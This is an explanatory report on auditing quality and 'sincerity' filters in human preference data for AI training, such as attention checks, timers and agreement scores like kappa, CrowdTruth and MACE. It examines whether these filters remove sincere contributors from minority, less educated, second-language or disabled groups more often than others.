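# Auditing sincerity filters for group-level disparities in AI preference data

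## What sincerity filters do and what an audit of them asks

Preference data are recorded human judgements, such as ratings, choices between answers, votes and written reasons, that developers use to train or steer an AI system. The companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude have collected them mainly for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a language model's answers, and a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which ones they prefer. The developer then trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Some comparisons depend on accuracy or taste, while others require a moral judgement, for instance about how a chatbot should speak to someone in mourning.

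A sincerity filter is any rule that removes or down-weights contributions because somebody thinks they do not express what the contributor believes. Contributors are the people whose judgements enter the data, whether a paper calls them annotators, raters or participants. Some click at random to collect the fee, and some have a chatbot do the work. Developers seldom use the term "sincerity filter" and talk about quality instead, but a quality filter, which removes careless, incoherent or machine-made work, often serves as a sincerity filter too.

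An audit of such a filter checks whether it drops sincere people of one religion, class, language group, disability group or culture more often than equally sincere people from other groups. If it does, the model learns from data that misrepresent what people think.

### One judgement on its way to training

Suppose a churchgoing woman in Brazil who learned some English at school signs up for paid rating work. She sees a message in which a user tells a chatbot "I'm struggling with a loss", an example from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). She must choose between a religious reply and a secular one, and she picks the religious one because she thinks it is wrong to console a mourner without mentioning God.

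The developer or a recruitment firm can screen out a contributor before she makes any judgements. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) recruited through Prolific, a platform for research participants, and admitted only people whose earlier work there had an approval rating above 95%. Other projects screen for language. The vendor that Zhang and colleagues used for their own dataset required some English even of contributors who would rate answers in Portuguese, French or Italian.

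Annotators also face checks during the task. An attention check is an item with a known right answer, used to catch people who are not reading, and a timer catches people who finish too fast. The Prolific study had two attention checks and a five-minute minimum, and the researchers checked again afterwards for signs of rushing. Together these steps removed about a quarter of the people recruited and left 1,095, which implies that roughly 365 were removed.

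Cleaning after collection often removes items instead of people. *Omni-Reward* (2025), which built a dataset of preferences across several media, discarded 38% of its samples: 23% because the stated criteria for judging were too vague or too specific, and 15% because annotators could not agree on the better output. The annotators were a small group of PhD students and the subject was not morality, so these percentages are weak evidence about moral data. But applying the same rule to moral data could remove real differences of opinion. If contributors disagreed about whether a chatbot should mention God, deleting the item for lack of consensus would also delete our churchgoer's answer and the evidence that people disagree.

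A judgement that passes these filters may still count for little when judgements are aggregated. If the developer trains only on the majority label for each item, the minority's choices are dropped. Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues interviewed 30 people who build datasets for *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024), and one complained that majority voting can "squash or stifle" diverse opinions on subjective tasks. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a gentler method, which multiplies the training error on each judgement by a weight. The weight can depend on how consistently the contributor answers, and a weight of zero has the same effect as deleting the judgement. An audit that counts only closed accounts would therefore miss judgements that were outvoted or given little weight.

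### Why developers filter, and what it would cost not to

Paid rating work rewards speed. Zhang and colleagues report that crowd workers often put speed before care, and they removed people who pasted in the same feedback or whom they suspected of using an AI tool to write it. Public consultations are an obvious target for pranksters and for organised groups that want their own principles to win. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) mentions one such consultation, an experiment in which about 1,000 US adults helped to shape a set of principles for an Anthropic model.

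Bad contributions do more damage when they favor the same answer. Suppose 60% of sincere contributors prefer answer A to answer B, and a fifth of all contributions come from people clicking at random. The recorded share for A is then 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 58%, so A still wins, by a smaller margin. If that fifth instead comes from a campaign that always votes for B, A's share falls to 48% and B wins.

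Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give the general formula, which they derive for raters under stress but which holds for any mixture:

p̄ = p₀ + fδ

Here p₀ is the undisturbed probability of preferring A, f is the fraction of contributions that have been disturbed, and δ is the size of the disturbance. Collecting more data of the same kind leaves fδ unchanged, and training can enlarge its effect. By their calculation, a shift in preference from 50% to 53% adds about 0.12 to the reward gap between two answers. In an ideal optimisation, that multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model. With λ at 0.1, the odds more than triple. This result is derived algebraically under assumptions, and nobody has measured the effect in a real system, but it explains why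 developers do not rely on large amounts of data alone to remove the problem.

A sincerity filter can itself eliminate a majority, even when every contributor is sincere. Suppose 200 of 1,000 sincere contributors belong to a religious minority, and 90% of the minority and 42% of the rest judge a certain answer wrong. That makes 516 people, a narrow majority. A filter then removes 30% of the minority and 5% of the others, regardless of how they answered. Of the 900 who remain, about 445, or 49.5%, judge the answer wrong, which is no longer a majority.

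### Four things that filters run together

Insincerity in the strict sense means professing a view one does not hold. Pranksters do this, as do people recruited to a campaign who vote as instructed and, less obviously, anxious workers who give the answer the client seems to want. Zhang and colleagues evidently had these workers in mind, since they told contributors to disregard what the company might value.

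An inattentive person who skims the question may have firm convictions about it but fail to record them. Fabrication by a bot or a language model involves no human judgement, although the boundary is unclear because our churchgoer might decide for herself and then ask a chatbot to put her reasons into better English. A developer who wants to know what people think has no reason to remove unusual but sincere beliefs, yet these can be flagged by the same checks as the other kinds of response. Someone with a rare conviction disagrees with the majority, as a random clicker does, and may explain that conviction in terms that a reviewer from another background finds incoherent.

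Ghafouri and colleagues add that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, a problem survey researchers have known about since the 1960s. In PRISM, a collection of conversations with language models that some 1,500 people rated, they found a contributor who had rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a polite offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. That person may not have been lying or even careless. Of 44 cases in which one person gave clearly different scores to identical content, the researchers classed 25 as answers with no real preference behind them and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. They would exclude or down-weight the first group and treat the second with caution. But the classification depends on their own judgment of whether the content offered any plausible basis for a preference, and 44 cases is a small sample.

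### The four outcomes, and what nobody can see

Any sincerity filter has four possible outcomes. The figures below are invented, for 1,000 contributors, 900 of whom are sincere. "Insincere" here means anyone whose contribution does not express a belief, including bots and skimmers.

| | Kept | Removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Insincere | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 875 | 125 | 1,000 |

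The removal rate is 12.5%. The wrongful removal rate, the share of sincere contributors whom the filter removes, is 45 out of 900, or 5%. A developer can get the removal rate from a log, but the wrongful removal rate requires knowing who was sincere. Nobody observes sincerity directly, and the only proxies for it, such as speed, consistency, agreement with others and writing style, are the ones the filter already uses.

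Removal rates alone don't show whether a filter treats groups equally. Two groups may both lose 12.5% of their members even though the filter caught bots in one and slow readers in the other. Unequal rates can also occur without unfair treatment, if fake accounts tend to claim membership of one group. An audit can begin by measuring the share of each group that the filter removes, provided that someone recorded who belongs to which group. The harder task is to determine whether sincere people in one group are more likely to be removed than sincere people in another. Insincere contributors whom the filter misses also matter. If it is lax with people who claim to be Muslims, for example, pranksters' answers may be counted as Muslims' preferences.

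### What developers disclose

Chalkidis used a list of ten questions to review the public documents for six families of language models from five companies, up to the GPT-5 documents of August 2025. One question was whether the developer had filtered its human preference data. Chalkidis calls the answers "very under-specified", and most of the available information dates from 2022 and 2023.

| Developer | Screening of contributors | Cleaning of preference data |
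|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (InstructGPT) | Chose about 40 contractors, partly for agreement with its own researchers on sensitive content and on rankings | Removed duplicate prompts and prompts with personal information |
| Anthropic (research behind the first Claude) | Took US workers with a "master" qualification and favoured the most prolific; did not filter on agreement | Dropped comparisons where the contributor had only the weakest preference |
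| Meta (Llama 2 and 3) | Tested grammar, reading and fit with its guidelines on sensitive topics, perhaps only for people who wrote model answers | Dropped pairs of near-identical answers |
| Google (Gemini, Gemma) and Alibaba (Qwen) | No account | No account |

The contrast between OpenAI and Anthropic matters for an audit. Views on what counts as sensitive are likely to differ by religion and culture, so choosing people who agree with the staff about it could narrow the range of views before collection starts. Whether this happened among those 40 contractors is unknown. For current models, Chalkidis found that several recent documents do not state whether or how the developer used human preference data. This may be partly because companies now generate much of their training data with other models.

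Research datasets come with more detail about how contributors were screened. Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues built at Meta, holds 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. During the contributors' training, about 9% of tasks were attention tests in which only one answer was relevant to the prompt, and anyone who failed two was removed. Contributors also had to write explanations for many of their choices, in English whatever language they were rating in, so that the vendor's staff could grade them. In the main phase, contributors could be removed for two or more low-quality explanations. In all, the project removed more than 350 people.

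Zhang and colleagues publish the age, gender, ethnicity, education and politics of the contributors in the dataset, but not of the 350 people they removed. Those 350 may have been a fair cross-section, or they may have been disproportionately people like our churchgoer, who could defend her choice well enough in Portuguese. They do report other losses. Contributors over 55 struggled with the software, needed help by video call and often submitted work late or incomplete, and the English requirement may have made less educated people harder to recruit. Neither is strictly a filter, but work that someone abandons because of awkward software can look a lot like neglect.

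The Prolific study likewise describes the demographics of the 1,095 people who remained. Chalkidis also does not report a breakdown by group of the people developers turned away for any of the six model families.

### What comes nearest to an audit

No published audit appears to compare how often a sincerity filter removes members of different groups from AI preference data. Some of the curators who spoke to Zhao and colleagues had seen such disparities, and one described quality filters that remove African-American and Hispanic-American vernacular because it is not "perfect English". Their accounts concern datasets in general and include no counts.

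Ghafouri and colleagues come closest. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, and scored each person by how much their ratings varied among prompts on one theme, relative to random sets of the same person's ratings. The more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale than the less consistent half. Filtering for consistency would have raised the average harm rating, whatever the filter's purpose. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but they give a count of 17 prompts in the appendix for what seems to be the same test, and the two figures are hard to reconcile.

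They then tested whether personal traits predict inconsistency, and found that race, gender, age, education, income, politics and the importance of religion explain almost none of it. This is mildly reassuring, but it falls well short of showing that the filter treats groups equally, because the model uses data from only 97 people and a cut-off can turn a small average difference into a large difference in removals. For LGBTQ contributors, the estimated gap in the inconsistency score is 0.033 with a standard error of 0.037, so the data are consistent with a true gap anywhere from about −0.04 to +0.11. Contributors typically differ from one another by about 0.09. If the true gap were near the top of that range, a cut-off at the median would remove most LGBTQ contributors. The analysis also does not include disability, native language or which religion a person follows.

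Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe their framework as an audit, but it addresses a different problem, "rater state shift". Long exposure to distressing material may change what a rater rewards, for instance towards answers that offer instant comfort and postpone advice. They propose to give a model 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety cases, and to measure features such as how early a validating sentence appears. A pilot would compare three training stages of one open model, Tulu 3. The September 2026 version contains a plan and no results, and its evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, not from preference ranking.

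Raters who share working conditions can make the same errors, and comparing their answers with each other then fails to expose those errors. If raters work in clusters of 200 and their errors have a modest correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. If most of a workforce were under strain, a filter that rewards agreement might flag the rested minority as unreliable. Tests on the finished model could not reveal this, because strained raters, lopsided recruitment and a lopsided filter can all skew its answers in the same way. To tell these causes apart, an auditor needs a record of who was removed and at which step.

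## Attention, speed and consistency checks

Automatic checks during a task are the easiest sincerity filters to study, because survey researchers have used them for years and some have recorded who fails. This evidence comes from questionnaires, not from people rating chatbot answers. Sincere raters probably fail these checks in the same ways as sincere survey respondents, since both read text on a screen and pick an option, usually for a small reward. Their failure rates may differ, because raters work for much longer and have more to lose.

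### What each check assumes

An instructed-response item tells people which answer to give, for example to tick "completely disagree" on this line. Using it to check attention assumes that anyone who reads the instruction will follow it. Someone answering in a second language may mistake the instruction for another opinion question. Rettig and Blom note in their review of these methods, in *Investigating Respondent Attention to Experimental Text Lengths* (2024), that a few people understand the instruction and refuse to follow it. Someone clicking at random on a five-point scale still passes one time in five.

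Other items present an implausible claim, such as "I was born on the 30th of February", and respondents who agree with it fail the check. The designer assumes that respondents will read the claim literally, but some may take it for a joke or an exaggeration and play along by agreeing. People with weaker English are presumably more likely to misjudge the tone.

An instruction manipulation check hides a command in the text above a question. Rettig and Blom asked people to ignore a question about Germany leaving the European Union and click on the survey's logo instead. Hardly anyone would do that by chance, so a pass is good evidence of reading. A failure is harder to interpret because someone with a settled view on the EU may skip the preamble and still answer sincerely. Rettig and Blom concede that their check cannot distinguish this person from a careless one. The same problem would arise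 with a contributor who already has a firm view on abortion or on mentioning God to a mourner.

Minimum completion times penalise fast readers because they are based on the assumption that careful reading takes everyone about the same time. Maximum times are meant to flag people who are distracted or juggling several jobs, but they can also flag people who read slowly, use a screen reader or work in a second language. The City of Tucson's *Equity Data Collection Accessible Survey Design* advises against time limits for this reason. Maximum times may also create class disparities, since a poor internet connection slows people down.

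Straight-lining means giving the same answer to every question in a grid. Filtering it out assumes that sincere answers vary from row to row, which is false when a rater has the same opinion of every row. Someone who thinks every reply to a mourner should mention God could sincerely give ten secular replies the lowest score.

### The 68-country survey

The largest published record of who fails attention checks comes from TISP, a survey of attitudes to science. *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries* (Mede, Cologna and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey, which collected 71,922 valid responses in 37 languages between November 2022 and August 2023. Near the start, respondents had to type the number 213 into a box. Later, an item in the middle of a set of statements about scientists and ordinary people told them to choose "strongly disagree".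 The software ended the survey for anyone who failed either check, and only people who completed it received vouchers or credit points.

Four percent of respondents who reached the number check failed it, compared with 24% of those who reached the "strongly disagree" check. Respondents in Brazil, India and Türkiye failed often, while those in Romania, Uruguay and the United Kingdom were much more likely to pass.

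Mede and colleagues then used regressions to predict failure from age, gender and education, the only characteristics they had asked about before the number check. Younger people, men and people without tertiary education were more likely to fail both checks. Age mattered little for the number check but a great deal for the "strongly disagree" check. If a 44-year-old fails the latter 24% of the time, the fitted slope implies a failure rate of about 40% for a 20-year-old and 16% for a 60-year-old. For education, the coefficient corresponds to failure rates of roughly 22% for people with tertiary education and 27% for those without. The published coefficients for gender are inconsistent with each other, so the size of that gap is unclear.

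They took this pattern as validation. Earlier research had found that young people, men and less educated people tend to fail attention checks, and because these checks removed the same groups, they concluded that the checks had "worked well". This reasoning is close to circular, because the earlier research identified inattentive people largely with similar checks. If such checks had always been harder for less educated people, researchers would find the same gap in each new study and count it as further confirmation.

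A little algebra shows why removal rates cannot settle the matter. Let *a* be the share of a group that is attentive, *c* the share of its inattentive members whom the check catches, and *w* the share of its attentive members whom it wrongly removes. The group's removal rate is then

R = (1 − a)c + aw

The survey yields R and leaves the other three unknown. Take removal rates of 22% for graduates and 27% for everyone else, and suppose that the check catches 90% of inattentive people:

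| | Inattentive | Attentive people removed | Total removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 24.4% | 0% | 22% |
| Non-graduates, if the check is fair | 30% | 0% | 27% |
| Non-graduates, if the check is biased | 24.4% | 6.6% | 27% |

In the last row, non-graduates are exactly as attentive as graduates, but the check still removes one in fifteen attentive non-graduates. The TISP figures give no reason to prefer either account, and the truth could be a mixture of the two.

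The differences between countries are just as hard to interpret. Respondents in India took the survey in English, which for many would have been a second language. Taking the survey in a second language cannot explain the result in Türkiye, where the survey was in Turkish. The recruiting firms also differed. Kieskompas supplied the samples in Romania and Uruguay, Prolific supplied part of the British sample, and a firm used in no other country supplied Brazil's. Some of the apparent national differences could come from the habits of the people each firm recruits.

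The "strongly disagree" check may also have removed more people who distrust scientists, even if they were no less attentive than anyone else. The eight statements around it all praise the common sense of ordinary people or accuse scientists of self-interest. A careless respondent who agreed with the whole list would therefore fail the check, while an equally careless one who rejected the whole list would pass by accident. A developer who places a similar item among moral questions could bias the results in the same way.

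Most of this is not visible in the finished dataset. Under the quotas for age and gender, a young man who failed left a place for another who passed, and weights later corrected for education. The questions on income, politics and religiosity came after both checks, so nobody can tell from TISP whether religious people failed more often. An audit of preference data would have the same problem if the developer asked about religion only after the checks.

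### Race and education

Other surveys have produced broadly similar findings, with exceptions. Blatte and Schaffner (2026), in *Surviving the screens*, summarise a 2014 study by Adam Berinsky and colleagues as showing that young, Black, male and less educated respondents are more likely to fail, but Rettig and Blom read the same study as finding hardly any difference by education. Alvarez, Atkeson and colleagues (2019), in *Paying Attention to Inattentive Survey Respondents*, found that young and less educated respondents failed instructed-response items more often. Blatte and Schaffner also cite a 2021 paper by Berinsky and others as a contrary result.

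In *Data Quality and Study Compliance Among College Students Across 2 Recruitment Sources*, Braitman, Strowger and colleagues (2022) put eight attention checks into an online survey of 407 students at an American university. Gender, age, Hispanic ethnicity, year of study and employment did not predict failure, but race did. Among Black students, 21.2% failed at least one check, compared with 10.5% of other students, and eight of the nine students who failed three or more were Black. Part of the gap reflects recruitment, because Black students more often came through the psychology department's pool, where students take part for course credit and failures were more common. The gap persisted within that pool, however.

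Braitman and colleagues suggest that removing people who fail attention checks may not limit a sample's diversity. By their figures, removing everyone who failed a check would reduce the Black share of the sample from about 28% to 25%. The change looks small even though the filter removes Black students at twice the rate of other students.

Excluding people who failed hardly changed the internal consistency of the study's worry, stress, depression and anxiety scales. Random answers should also weaken the correlations between related scales, but stress and anxiety correlated at 0.92 among those who failed and 0.77 among those who passed. Perhaps many of those who failed were answering meaningfully and had slipped on one item out of eight. However, straight-lining would also produce a high correlation, so the result doesn't establish that they were.

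Rettig and Blom offer better evidence on education because they used a panel recruited at random from the German population, while most earlier work relied on volunteers or students. In November 2018 they gave 4,026 people texts of 58 to 347 words containing the hidden command to click on the logo. The pass rate fell from 79.4% with the shortest text to 41.1% with the longest. Across all lengths, their figures imply that about 52% of people in the lowest education group passed, compared with 65% of those with a degree. Women and older people also passed more often.

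The experiment helps address a question TISP leaves open, which is whether less educated people failed because they found the reading hard. If they did, the gap should have widened as the text got longer, and Rettig and Blom found no consistent sign of this. That is some evidence of a real difference in attention, but people may also have failed because the request was so strange, which was equally true at every length. A survey of German residents conducted in German is also weak evidence about people rating in a second language.

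Contrary to a common worry, people on smartphones were more likely to pass than people of the same age on computers or tablets. An earlier study that Rettig and Blom cite found no difference by device.

### A timer that looks fair

Rettig and Blom also recorded how long each person spent on the page, so one filter can be checked against the other. They flagged anyone who took less than 300 milliseconds per word, a cut-off suggested by other researchers. The timer and the logo check gave the same result for 83% of people. Another 10.2% were flagged as too fast but passed the logo check, which they could hardly have done without reading the instruction. The remaining 6.9% took long enough but missed the instruction.

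Since 60.8% of the sample passed the logo check, the timer would have wrongly removed about 17% of the people who demonstrably read the text. The published percentages imply wrongful removal rates of about 20% for attentive people with a degree and 13% for those in the lowest education group. Less educated people were also overrepresented among the people who had not read the text but whom the timer missed, making up 25.3% of that group but only 15.5% of the sample.

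These two errors almost cancel out. People with a degree were 33.2% of the full sample and 33.1% of those the timer kept. An auditor who compared removal rates by education would conclude that the timer was neutral, when it was discarding careful graduates and keeping less educated people who had skipped the text. Here the people wrongly removed were from the more advantaged group, but in another setting they could be from the disadvantaged group, and the errors could be just as well hidden.

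The calculation assumes that the logo check correctly separates attentive from inattentive participants. That assumption is reasonable for people who passed but less so for those who failed, since some of them may have read the instruction and ignored it. The Prolific study's five-minute minimum applied to a whole session, where fast and slow pages average out, so its error rate could be quite different.

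### Disability and neurodivergence

Nobody seems to have measured how often screen-reader users fail attention checks. Practical advice describes the obstacles they face but not how many people those obstacles stop. According to Mississippi State University's *Online Survey Recommendations to Improve Accessibility* (2026), screen-reader users can get stuck in a comment box attached to an answer option unless that option comes last. They may find ranking questions hard in any format, and they can't use the drag-and-drop version in newer surveys built with Qualtrics, a widely used survey tool. Developers who ask contributors to rank chatbot answers by dragging them would create the same obstacle.

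Some people are excluded before they reach the checks. *Participation of People With Disabilities in Web-Based Research* cites a review of 300 medical and clinical trials, more than 90% of which excluded people with intellectual disabilities, although reasonable adjustments could have let them take part. Those exclusions came from eligibility rules in medical research, so they show only that a count of failed checks can miss people excluded earlier.

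There is one small dataset on neurodivergence. *Standard experimental paradigm designs and data exclusion practices in cognitive psychology* (Siritzky, Cox and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "shadow bias" for a skew that an exclusion rule introduces without anyone noticing. The researchers examined data from an earlier project in which participants filled in about 20 questionnaires in an hour. Three simple multiple-choice attention checks were spread among the questionnaires, and participants who answered one wrongly got feedback and another try. The rule excluded only people who needed four attempts at one check or seven across all three. The researchers compared the 33 people it excluded with the 919 who met all the study's requirements.

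| Questionnaire | Excluded (33) | Kept (919) | Chance that a random excluded person scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD symptoms | 55.3 | 44.1 | 63% |
| Autism symptoms | 21.9 | 19.0 | 65% |
| Trait anxiety | 2.48 | 2.38 | 61% |
| Impulsivity | 69.9 | 62.3 | 70% |
| Obsessive-compulsive symptoms | 24.6 | 16.6 | 69% |

The last column converts Siritzky and colleagues' effect sizes to percentages, where 50% would mean no difference. The excluded group also scored lower on conscientiousness and self-control. These are moderate differences in questionnaire scores, and the researchers did not check whether anyone had a diagnosis.

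The comparison is weak because the scores come from the same questionnaires that the excluded people may have filled in carelessly, and its small size makes this worse. Careless respondents tend to score near the middle of a scale, as Braitman and colleagues note, and most people score below the middle on symptom scales. The 33 excluded students could therefore appear more autistic, anxious and distractible than the rest because they were bored, even if they had no symptoms. Researchers would need diagnoses, or scores collected on another occasion, to tell whether the groups differ in these traits or only in how carefully they answered.

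A genuine difference would not by itself show that the checks were wrong. A person with ADHD who loses focus during the fifteenth questionnaire may well have misread questions near the failed check, in which case including those answers would misrepresent that person's views. If the same person would answer well in a ten-minute session, the problem is the length of the task rather than the check.

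### What checks catch and what they miss

The case for keeping attention checks is that the answers they remove are worse on average. *Survey Attention and Self-Reported Political Behavior* compared survey answers with administrative records in Orange County, California, and found that attentive respondents gave accurate answers more often. In the survey by Alvarez and colleagues, respondents who failed trap questions answered faster, gave more non-opinions and made less consistent choices. Ignoring inattention distorted estimates of political attitudes.

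Small groups may need these checks most. Blatte and Schaffner found that, even after the polling firm had removed speeders and straight-liners from a large American survey, 4% to 6% of respondents supported two opposite policies. Such respondents were more common among people who had ticked a box saying they belonged to a minority, and they can shift a small group's average even when they barely affect that of the whole sample. A developer who dropped all checks out of concern for minorities might therefore measure their views less accurately. But neither this argument nor the Orange County comparison shows that the checks wrongly flag sincere people at equally low rates in every group.

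Checks are much weaker against people who are trying to pass. *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues, 2020) examined 62,639 interviews from six sources for the Pew Research Center. It counted respondents as bogus if they reported living abroad, gave several irrelevant written answers, took the survey more than once or approved of everything. The attention check told people to choose "Silver", and the speed check flagged anyone who finished in under three minutes, compared with a median of seven minutes. Of the bogus respondents, 84% chose "Silver", 87% passed the speed check and 76% passed both checks.

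The two checks performed worst in the sample from a crowdsourcing platform, where people do small online jobs for pay. This is the setting closest to AI rating work. The checks caught 7% of bogus respondents there, compared with an average of 29% in the survey panels. Bogus respondents on the platform were also slower than the others, taking a median of 701 seconds compared with 489. Pew cites another research team's explanation that people who hide their location behind server farms may have trouble reading English and may be doing several jobs at once.

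A maximum response time based on those times could exclude sincere contributors who read in a second language, since they would show the same delay, partly for the same reason. Pew's definition of "bogus" has a similar problem, because a sincere person who misunderstands a question can also give an irrelevant written answer.

By a rough estimate, more than half of the people who failed the attention check were not bogus by Pew's definition. Only 1.4% of all respondents failed by choosing something other than "Silver". If Pew's six samples were about equal in size, roughly 4% of all respondents were bogus, and about 0.6% were both bogus and failed the check. Many of the people who failed but weren't bogus had probably stopped reading, which is a fair reason to distrust their answers but is not fraud.

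Most of these surveys used one or two checks per person, whereas rating projects repeat them. Under a rule like Community Alignment's, which allowed only one failure, small differences in failure rates can lead to larger differences in how many people are removed. Suppose that contributors take 20 tests, and that attentive native speakers independently fail each test 2% of the time and attentive second-language readers 4% of the time. About 6% of the native speakers and 19% of the second-language readers would fail at least twice and be removed.

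## Filters that score people by agreement with others

While attention checks and timers test how people work, agreement-based filters use their answers. A developer scores each contributor by how closely their answers match those of other people or of a model, and drops the lowest scorers. This needs no trap questions, so it also works on data collected years ago. It makes sense when every item has a right answer, such as whether a photo shows a dog, because careful people will mostly find that answer and so agree. But on a moral question, a low score may mean only that the contributor holds an unpopular view.

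### Average agreement

The simplest score takes each pair of contributors, finds the share of items on which they gave the same answer, and averages these shares for each person. Suppose contributors judge a series of acts. A religious group that makes up 10% of them calls each act wrong 80% of the time, and the other 90% do so 20% of the time. Overall, 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 26%, of the answers are "wrong" and 74% are "not wrong". A person who answers "wrong" with probability *w* will agree with a random other contributor with probability

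0.26w + 0.74(1 − w)

| Contributor | w | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Always clicks the majority answer | 0 | 0.74 |
| Sincere majority member | 0.2 | 0.644 |
| Coin-flipper | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Sincere minority member | 0.8 | 0.356 |

A filter that removes the lowest scorers first would remove sincere minority members, then coin-flippers, and finally people who click the popular answer without reading. Minority members' scores would rise only slowly with the size of their group. Their expected agreement is 0.32 + 0.36*g*, where *g* is the group's share of contributors, so they match the coin-flippers only when their group makes up half of all contributors.

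This example is extreme because the two groups differ on every item. Suppose instead that they differ this way on only one item in five, and that every sincere person gives the same answer 90% of the time on the rest. Expected agreement is then 0.78 for the majority, 0.73 for the minority and still 0.50 for the coin-flipper. A cautious cut-off would now remove only coin-flippers, while a stricter one would start removing the minority before the majority. The filter's harm therefore depends on how much of the task is morally contested and how many people the developer removes.

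Cohen's kappa, a widely used alternative, corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which two people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept their usual mix of answers but ignored the items. The filter averages each person's kappas with everyone else. In the first example, kappa would be about zero for everybody, because nobody's answers depend on which act they are judging. If the groups instead swap places on half of the acts, with the minority excusing what the majority condemns, sincere majority members average 0.29, coin-flippers and people who always press the same button average zero, and sincere minority members average −0.29. Raw agreement can reward people who always press the same button, while kappa scores them no higher than coin-flippers, but sincere minority members still score lowest.

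A developer who reads either score as a measure of quality assumes that each question has one right answer, because disagreement between two people is evidence against one of them only if they cannot both be answering well. The formulas themselves do not make this assumption. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, add that removing people with low agreement always raises the overall figure, however good their work, and that this process has no natural stopping point until one person is left. A rise in agreement after cleaning therefore shows nothing about sincerity.

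### CrowdTruth

Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *CrowdTruth 2.0*, set out to stop treating every disagreement as an error. They argue that an unclear item should not count against the people who disagree about it, so they score items, answer options and contributors together. Each contributor's quality score is a product:

WQS = WWA × WUA

Worker-worker agreement (WWA) is a person's average similarity to each other contributor who judged the same items. Worker-unit agreement (WUA) compares the person's answer on each item with the combined answers of everyone else. Similarity is the cosine between lists of answers. When each person picks one option, two answers have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. If the others split 74 to 26, the popular answer has a similarity of 0.94 to the combined answers and the unpopular one has a similarity of 0.33.

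All scores start at 1. A program then recalculates them repeatedly until they stabilize, giving less weight to contributors with low scores and to items on which people disagree.

In the first example, where the minority dissents on every act, the first round gives about 0.70 to the person who always clicks the popular answer, 0.53 to a sincere majority member, 0.32 to a coin-flipper and 0.16 to a sincere minority member. The order is the same as before, but both terms measure agreement, so multiplying them counts it twice. The majority member's score is now 3.3 times the minority member's, up from 1.8 times under raw agreement. The loop then increases the disparity, because in the second round the minority supplies only about 3% of the weight in worker-worker agreement, down from 10%, and its members get less credit for agreeing with each other.

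The allowance for disputed items protects minority contributors a little. An item with a 74–26 split starts with a quality score of about 0.62, compared with 0.82 for a 90–10 split, so it counts about three-quarters as much towards a contributor's score. But smaller minorities get less protection, because their dissent makes an item look less disputed. Dumitrache and colleagues suggest that worker-worker agreement can help identify "communities of thought". An auditor could look for these in the pairwise similarities, before averaging hides them.

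### MACE

MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) assumes a single right answer outright. Hovy and colleagues describe how they imagine the data arising:

1. Each item has one true label, which nobody observes.
2. On each item, a contributor either tries, with probability θ, or spams.
3. Someone who tries gives the true label.
4. Someone who spams draws an answer from a personal habit, such as usually clicking the first option, and the habit is the same for every item.

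An algorithm then searches for the true labels, habits and values of θ that best explain the recorded answers. Each person's θ serves as their competence score.

Hovy and colleagues assume that people who try always find the correct label. They concede that this is not always true and say they assumed it to keep the model simple. The assumption causes a more serious problem with moral data, because the model can treat a departure from the supposed truth only as spam. In the version of the example where the groups swap places on half of the acts, a sincere majority member gives the majority's verdict 80% of the time. If MACE takes the majority's verdicts as the truth, this corresponds to a θ of 0.6 (trying on 60% of items and guessing right on half of the rest). A sincere minority member gives those verdicts 20% of the time, less often than a coin-flipper. Since θ cannot fall below zero, the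 minority member and the coin-flipper would both score near zero.

MACE works well on the kind of task it was designed for. Hovy and colleagues tested it on word meanings, the order of events and whether one sentence follows from another, all with answer keys from experts. On all three tasks, θ from the best version of MACE had a correlation of 0.90 or 0.91 with the share of items each person got right, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for raw agreement and 0.13 to 0.80 for kappa. Most moral questions have no such answer key. Hovy and colleagues meant MACE to weight people differently and keep everyone in the data, but other researchers have since used a cut-off on θ to exclude contributors.

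### Tests against known spammers

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested all three scores on two datasets that still included the people the original researchers had marked as spammers. In DICES-350, 123 Americans, 19 of them marked as spammers, rated the safety of 350 chatbot conversations on a three-point scale. In the second dataset, a survey, 207 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a platform for small online jobs, used a seven-point scale to answer 16 questions about their experience of such work. Forty of them were marked as spammers. DICES is similar to moral preference data, since people's views on what a chatbot should not say are often moral. The survey is less similar, though it also asks for opinions.

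Fleisig and colleagues ranked contributors by each score, removed progressively more from the bottom, and compared the results with random removal. On the MTurk survey, no score at any cut-off separated spammers from others more accurately than removing nobody. Removing a person improves accuracy only if that person is a spammer, so at every cut-off at least half of the people removed were not marked as spam.

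On DICES, kappa and MACE did better than removing nobody as long as they removed fewer than 10% of contributors, and they did best at 2% to 4%. That is about five people at most, so about 14 or more of the 19 marked spammers stayed in even at the best cut-off. CrowdTruth quickly did worse than removing nobody.

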